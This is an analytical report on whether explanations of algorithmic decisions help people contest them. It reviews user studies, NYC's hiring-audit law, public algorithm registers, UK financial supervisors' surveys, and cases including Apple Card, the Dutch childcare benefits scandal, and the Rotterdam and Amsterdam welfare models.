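State and colleagues asked legal experts whether three kinds of explanation would satisfy the law. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of in-house adviser to a bank that refuses customers with a risk score of 0.5 or more. They saw SHAP values, counterfactuals, and rules that gave both the reason for the decision and a way to change it. The researchers also interviewed six legal professionals, who could speak more freely about the conflict between the bank and its customer.

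The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. They judged each explanation largely by whether it would let the customer use her rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Their difficulty is worrying because, in the scenario, the explanations were meant for an ordinary bank customer, who would normally have less practice than a lawyer at reading such documents.

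The study can show what kinds of objection lawyers raise, but nine questionnaires are too few to estimate how common each one is. State and colleagues used a hypothetical bank because they lacked the time and resources to study a real one. They assumed that the bank told the truth, and they considered only part of the GDPR.

They describe an earlier project that might meet some of the experts' objections. Its researchers worked with regulators to define 13 categories of explanation for loan decisions, then built a demonstration that used the system's audit trail to write explanations in ordinary language for eight of them. These explanations included how the data had been collected, information that SHAP values leave out. The woman with someone else's missed payments in her file could find the name of the credit agency that supplied them more useful than knowing that they lowered her score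 by 55 points.

A bank's legal adviser also does a different job from an auditor or a bank supervisor. The adviser judges whether an explanation is lawful, while an auditor has to find the wrong letters among thousands of correct ones. State and colleagues did not set out to test auditing. Researchers who wanted to test it would have to hide known faults in a set of decision records and count how many the auditors found with and without explanations.

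### Testing whether people can contest a decision

The table shows what the main studies measured.

| Study | Liking | Understanding | Better decisions | Finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers (ASU News) | No | No | Yes, by repayment | Yes, when officers overruled mistakes |
| Competition screeners (Lane and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, against an expert panel | Yes, when screeners overruled mistakes |
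| Loan allocation (Chan) | Whether people chose to look | No | In the second experiment | No, the explanation named the bias |
| Parole (Daish and colleagues) | Ease of use | Two factual questions | Accuracy and gaps between groups | No, the explanations were random |
| Loan approval (Cau and Spano) | Written comments | Self-rated | Yes, by accuracy | On three loans |
| Ratings of counterfactuals (Liedeker and colleagues) | Yes | Self-rated | No | No |
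| Legal experts (State and colleagues) | Opinions | Yes | No | No |

None of these studies followed a refused applicant through a complaint to see whether she got a wrong decision corrected. The two that most directly measured whether people could find faults involved staff and screeners, who could see the whole application and overrule the AI themselves. An applicant has only her refusal letter and her own knowledge of the facts, and she has to persuade someone else to change the decision.

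Researchers could test this without a real bank by giving each participant an invented life history and a refusal based on a file with one mistake, such as another person's missed payments. Some participants would receive a list of reasons, some a counterfactual, and some a copy of the data. The researchers would then count how many in each group asked for the right correction. They would also need to include refusals without mistakes, because otherwise a letter that made everyone complain would look like the best one.

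## Audits and investigations of systems in use

Investigators of real systems rarely got their answers from the explanations given to individuals. They relied on stored records, statistics about many decisions, or a copy of the model. Where a law left it to companies or public bodies to publish information, many published nothing, and outsiders often could not tell whether they should have.

### New York City's hiring law

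Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can use a tool with any ratio if it posts the results on its website and tells candidates about the tool.

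For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, and 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside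 a company can tell whether its silence is lawful.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. An employer's lawyers might well prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing numbers that a rejected candidate could use in court.

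Employers had also left out a fifth of the ratios, as the city's rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of these were for Indigenous groups. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave other important matters to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Two audits with the same ratios might therefore rest on quite different evidence.

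The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller published the results in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

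Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to have received much evidence because its complaints line lost most of the test calls.

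All 32 companies had published an audit, so the Comptroller's figures describe the quality of published audits, not how many employers should have published one. Only someone with the power to inspect companies internally could find out that number. *Null Compliance* recommends a simpler rule covering any software that turns a candidate's data into a score or rank, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would then have much less to interpret, and a missing audit would be stronger evidence that an employer had broken the rule.

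### Public registers of algorithms

The UK government asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use in decisions that affect people, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024 it announced that this would become compulsory for central government departments. The government describes the standard as internationally renowned as best practice in a post on its Data in government blog, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

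The register started slowly. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a later collection of the records, has 136 from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. Police forces, which the requirement does not cover, have barely taken part. DSIT, which runs the register, confirmed in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that it had received only two records about policing.

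Nobody has published a full list of tools, so we can't tell what share these 136 records cover. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows a body to withhold information that could harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or let people game the system. Some of these exemptions are reasonable, but fraud detection is the kind of use where a wrongly suspected person would most want to know that a model exists.

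In Australia, many federal bodies must publish a statement about their use of AI. University of Sydney researchers looked for these statements and found that few were available through a clear, direct link, according to the research centre ADM+S. They found no statement for 30 bodies that they thought the policy might cover, though the agency in charge considered those bodies exempt. This is another case of null compliance, involving government agencies instead of employers. City & State (2026) reports that New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, a practice the State Comptroller criticised in a separate audit.

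Checking a register against other evidence, such as contracts with software vendors, could make it more complete. Even then, it would mainly help journalists, researchers and lawyers decide which systems to investigate. A person who has lost a benefit could learn from it that the office uses a model, but not what the model did in her case.

### What financial firms know about their models

A company can explain a decision properly only if its own staff understand the model. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, have asked firms about this in two recent surveys. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of the firms that used AI also used some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used,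 and 34% said they understood it completely.

The firms mostly blamed models they had bought from others. The next survey, published in October 2026, separated systems built in-house from those bought from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Some 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24% said so of those they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024.

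A bank that does not understand a vendor's model can only repeat the vendor's explanation for an applicant's low score, and the vendor has little reason to point out its own mistakes.

Firms in the surveys graded their own knowledge, and nobody tested it. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full survey. It also reports that the supervisors warned against direct comparisons with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed. The figures cover all uses of AI, most of which have nothing to do with lending, and about 31% of the systems were in operations and IT.

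Supervisors can also examine firms' use of AI directly. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published the same month, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work. It found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to the summary in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026). Supervisory work is more informative than a questionnaire because a firm that does not monitor its model may not know how poorly it understands the model.

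### Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not tell him why. Apple's co-founder, Steve Wozniak, reported something similar, and many people concluded that the algorithm was sexist. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

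The state's financial regulator investigated and published its findings in New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and analysed them by regression. In its simplest form, this method estimates

outcome = a + b × (applicant is a woman) + effects of credit score, income, debts and so on

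If b is close to zero, women and men with the same finances got similar results. The regulator found no violation and no policy of treating women differently.

It also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank was able to do so in every case, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Many complainants thought that spouses who shared finances should get the same terms. But their credit histories could look different to the bank if, for example, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

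The bank had reasons for its decisions, but its customers could not get them. American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they offer a new customer a lower limit than the customer wanted. The bank also made cardholders wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit, but dropped this rule after the complaints. It later published more about how it makes decisions and started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 of them had received a card by the time of the report.

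A better explanation would probably have prevented much of the anger, but to clear the bank, the regulator needed the stored data on everyone else.

The regression compares women and men with the same credit history, so it does not count any disadvantage women faced in building that history. The regulator acknowledges that lawful credit scores can carry past discrimination forward. It did not publish the estimate of b or explain how it identified the women in the data, so outsiders cannot check the result.

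A regression would also miss mistakes in individual files. The regulator cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. If such errors affect women and men equally, b can be zero while thousands of people pay too much. An applicant is more likely than a statistician to find one of these errors, if someone tells her what the bank relied on.

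### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims by how likely they were to be wrong, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Parents the authority suspected could lose the allowance and have to repay all they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

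People the authority had selected could not find out why. Some asked for their files and received pages of blacked-out text. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who reviewed high-risk claims did not know the reasons either, because the system gave them a score without an explanation. An official who knew only that a file was risky would naturally look for something wrong with it.

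Parents, a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws spent years uncovering the facts, largely from internal documents. In 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority had written in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but the memo became public only in 2020. That year the Dutch data protection authority, which could demand access to the systems, found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021.

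The model was only part of the scandal. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the courts long accepted that a family could lose its entire allowance over a small mistake. A good explanation of the risk score would not have changed either practice, but it might have revealed the use of nationality years earlier, since even a short list of the model's inputs would have included it.

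### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It was a set of boosted decision trees with 315 inputs, including caseworkers' impressions of how people looked. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, then obtained the model, its code and the data used to train it. The journalists published their analysis with the magazine *Wired* in 2023. They could change one characteristic of an invented person and see how the model's score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score.

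Theorists recommend this test to auditors with access to a model. No recipient could have reached the result from her own case, because a mother under investigation could not rerun the model with her sex changed to male. Someone who saw only the list of 315 inputs could have guessed that language might matter, but not in which direction or how much.

With access to the model, the journalists could show that it gave mothers higher scores than otherwise similar people, but not how many mothers the city had investigated without good reason. To find that out, they would have needed the result of each investigation and results for a random sample of people whom the model had not flagged. Most of the other authorities that Lighthouse approached refused to hand over comparable material, and Rotterdam got the worst publicity partly because it was the most open.

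### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look. It was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. It used only 15 features, such as earlier benefit claims and the number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, age and nationality and hired outside experts to review the model. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

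*MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported on the model in June 2025, with access to it and the city's data. In tests on past cases, an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023.

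During the pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Some of the reversal may have been chance, because there were so few applications. But the city had built the model to send fewer people to investigators, so its failure to beat the caseworkers was reason enough to stop. The city could discover this failure only by running the model on new cases and checking what the investigators found, because the curves showed exactly how the model reached each score but not how well it would perform. Amsterdam's careful preparation didn't produce a good model, but it led the city to run a pilot and measure the results before the model could affect many people.

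### Lawsuits over refused care

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used the nH Predict tool to estimate how long older patients will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in November 2023. They say staff ended payment on the date the tool predicted, against the advice of the patients' doctors, and that the company refused to show patients the tool's reports because they were proprietary. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and does not decide what the company pays for.

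In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions, so a court can examine whether they did. The judge did not find that the tool was wrong or that staff had followed it blindly.

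The lawsuit's best-known claim, that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, is weak evidence of how many refusals were wrong overall. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the reversals show errors in only about 0.18% of all refusals (0.9 × 0.2%). The error rate among the other 99.8% could be very low or very high, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, while many others are too ill to try.

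A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the company refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is suspicious, but the company could have changed its policy at the same time as its software. The decision records would be much better evidence. If they showed that payments usually ended on the day the tool predicted, even for patients whose doctors had asked for more time, it would be hard to argue that the tool was only a guide.

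Similar records have already embarrassed another insurer, Cigna. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a system that compared diagnoses with treatments. Cigna answered that the system was a simple sorting tool and not AI, which may be true but does not explain how a doctor could review a claim in about a second. A patient who read that her treatment was medically unnecessary could not have known how little time the doctor had spent on her claim.

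### The cases compared

| Case | What the people affected could learn | Evidence that exposed or cleared the system | What that evidence left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Very little about why their limit was low | Outcome statistics for nearly 400,000 applicants, and stored reasons for each complainant, cleared the bank | Whether credit histories reflect past discrimination |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Not why the authority had selected them | Internal records, and the data protection authority's access to the system, exposed it | How much of the harm the model caused |
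| Rotterdam | Little about their scores | Access to the model, code and training data exposed it | How many people the city investigated without good reason |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city's plans, through the recipients' council | Outcome statistics from the pilot led the city to drop it | Whether the reversed bias was partly chance |
| UnitedHealth | Not the tool's prediction, according to the lawsuit | Refusal rates and successful appeals raised suspicion but proved little | Whether staff simply followed the tool |
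| Cigna | That their treatment was not medically necessary | Stored records of review times exposed the process | How many refusals were wrong |

No explanation given to an individual exposed any of these systems. The closest to an exception is Apple Card, where explanations of individual decisions helped clear the bank, but the bank gave them to a regulator that could compare them with the bank's policy and data.

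This pattern may reflect which cases become public as much as how well explanations work. If a refusal letter cites missed payments and the applicant gets the lender to correct its mistaken record, no journalist will write about it. Explanations are most likely to succeed by helping people correct individual errors like this. Faults that affect thousands of people are more newsworthy and harder to detect from a single letter, so a list of scandals will make explanations look less useful than they are.

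Journalists and regulators also choose systems that somebody already suspects. Three of the six cases concern Dutch public bodies. Reporters there had good reason to look after the childcare scandal, and some cities were willing to open their files, so the count isn't evidence that Dutch models are unusually bad. The table would probably omit both a model that worked well for ten years and a harmful one whose owner kept no records.

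Routine inspections suffer less from this problem. The New York regulator regularly examines all state-chartered banks for unfair lending, whether or not anyone has complained. In its Apple Card report, it mentions that the previous year's examinations of other institutions had found poor staff training, weak checks on outside companies involved in lending, and too much discretion for the employees who assess loans. It does not say how many institutions it examined or how many had each fault. With those numbers, readers could begin to estimate how common such faults are, including at banks that nobody has complained about.
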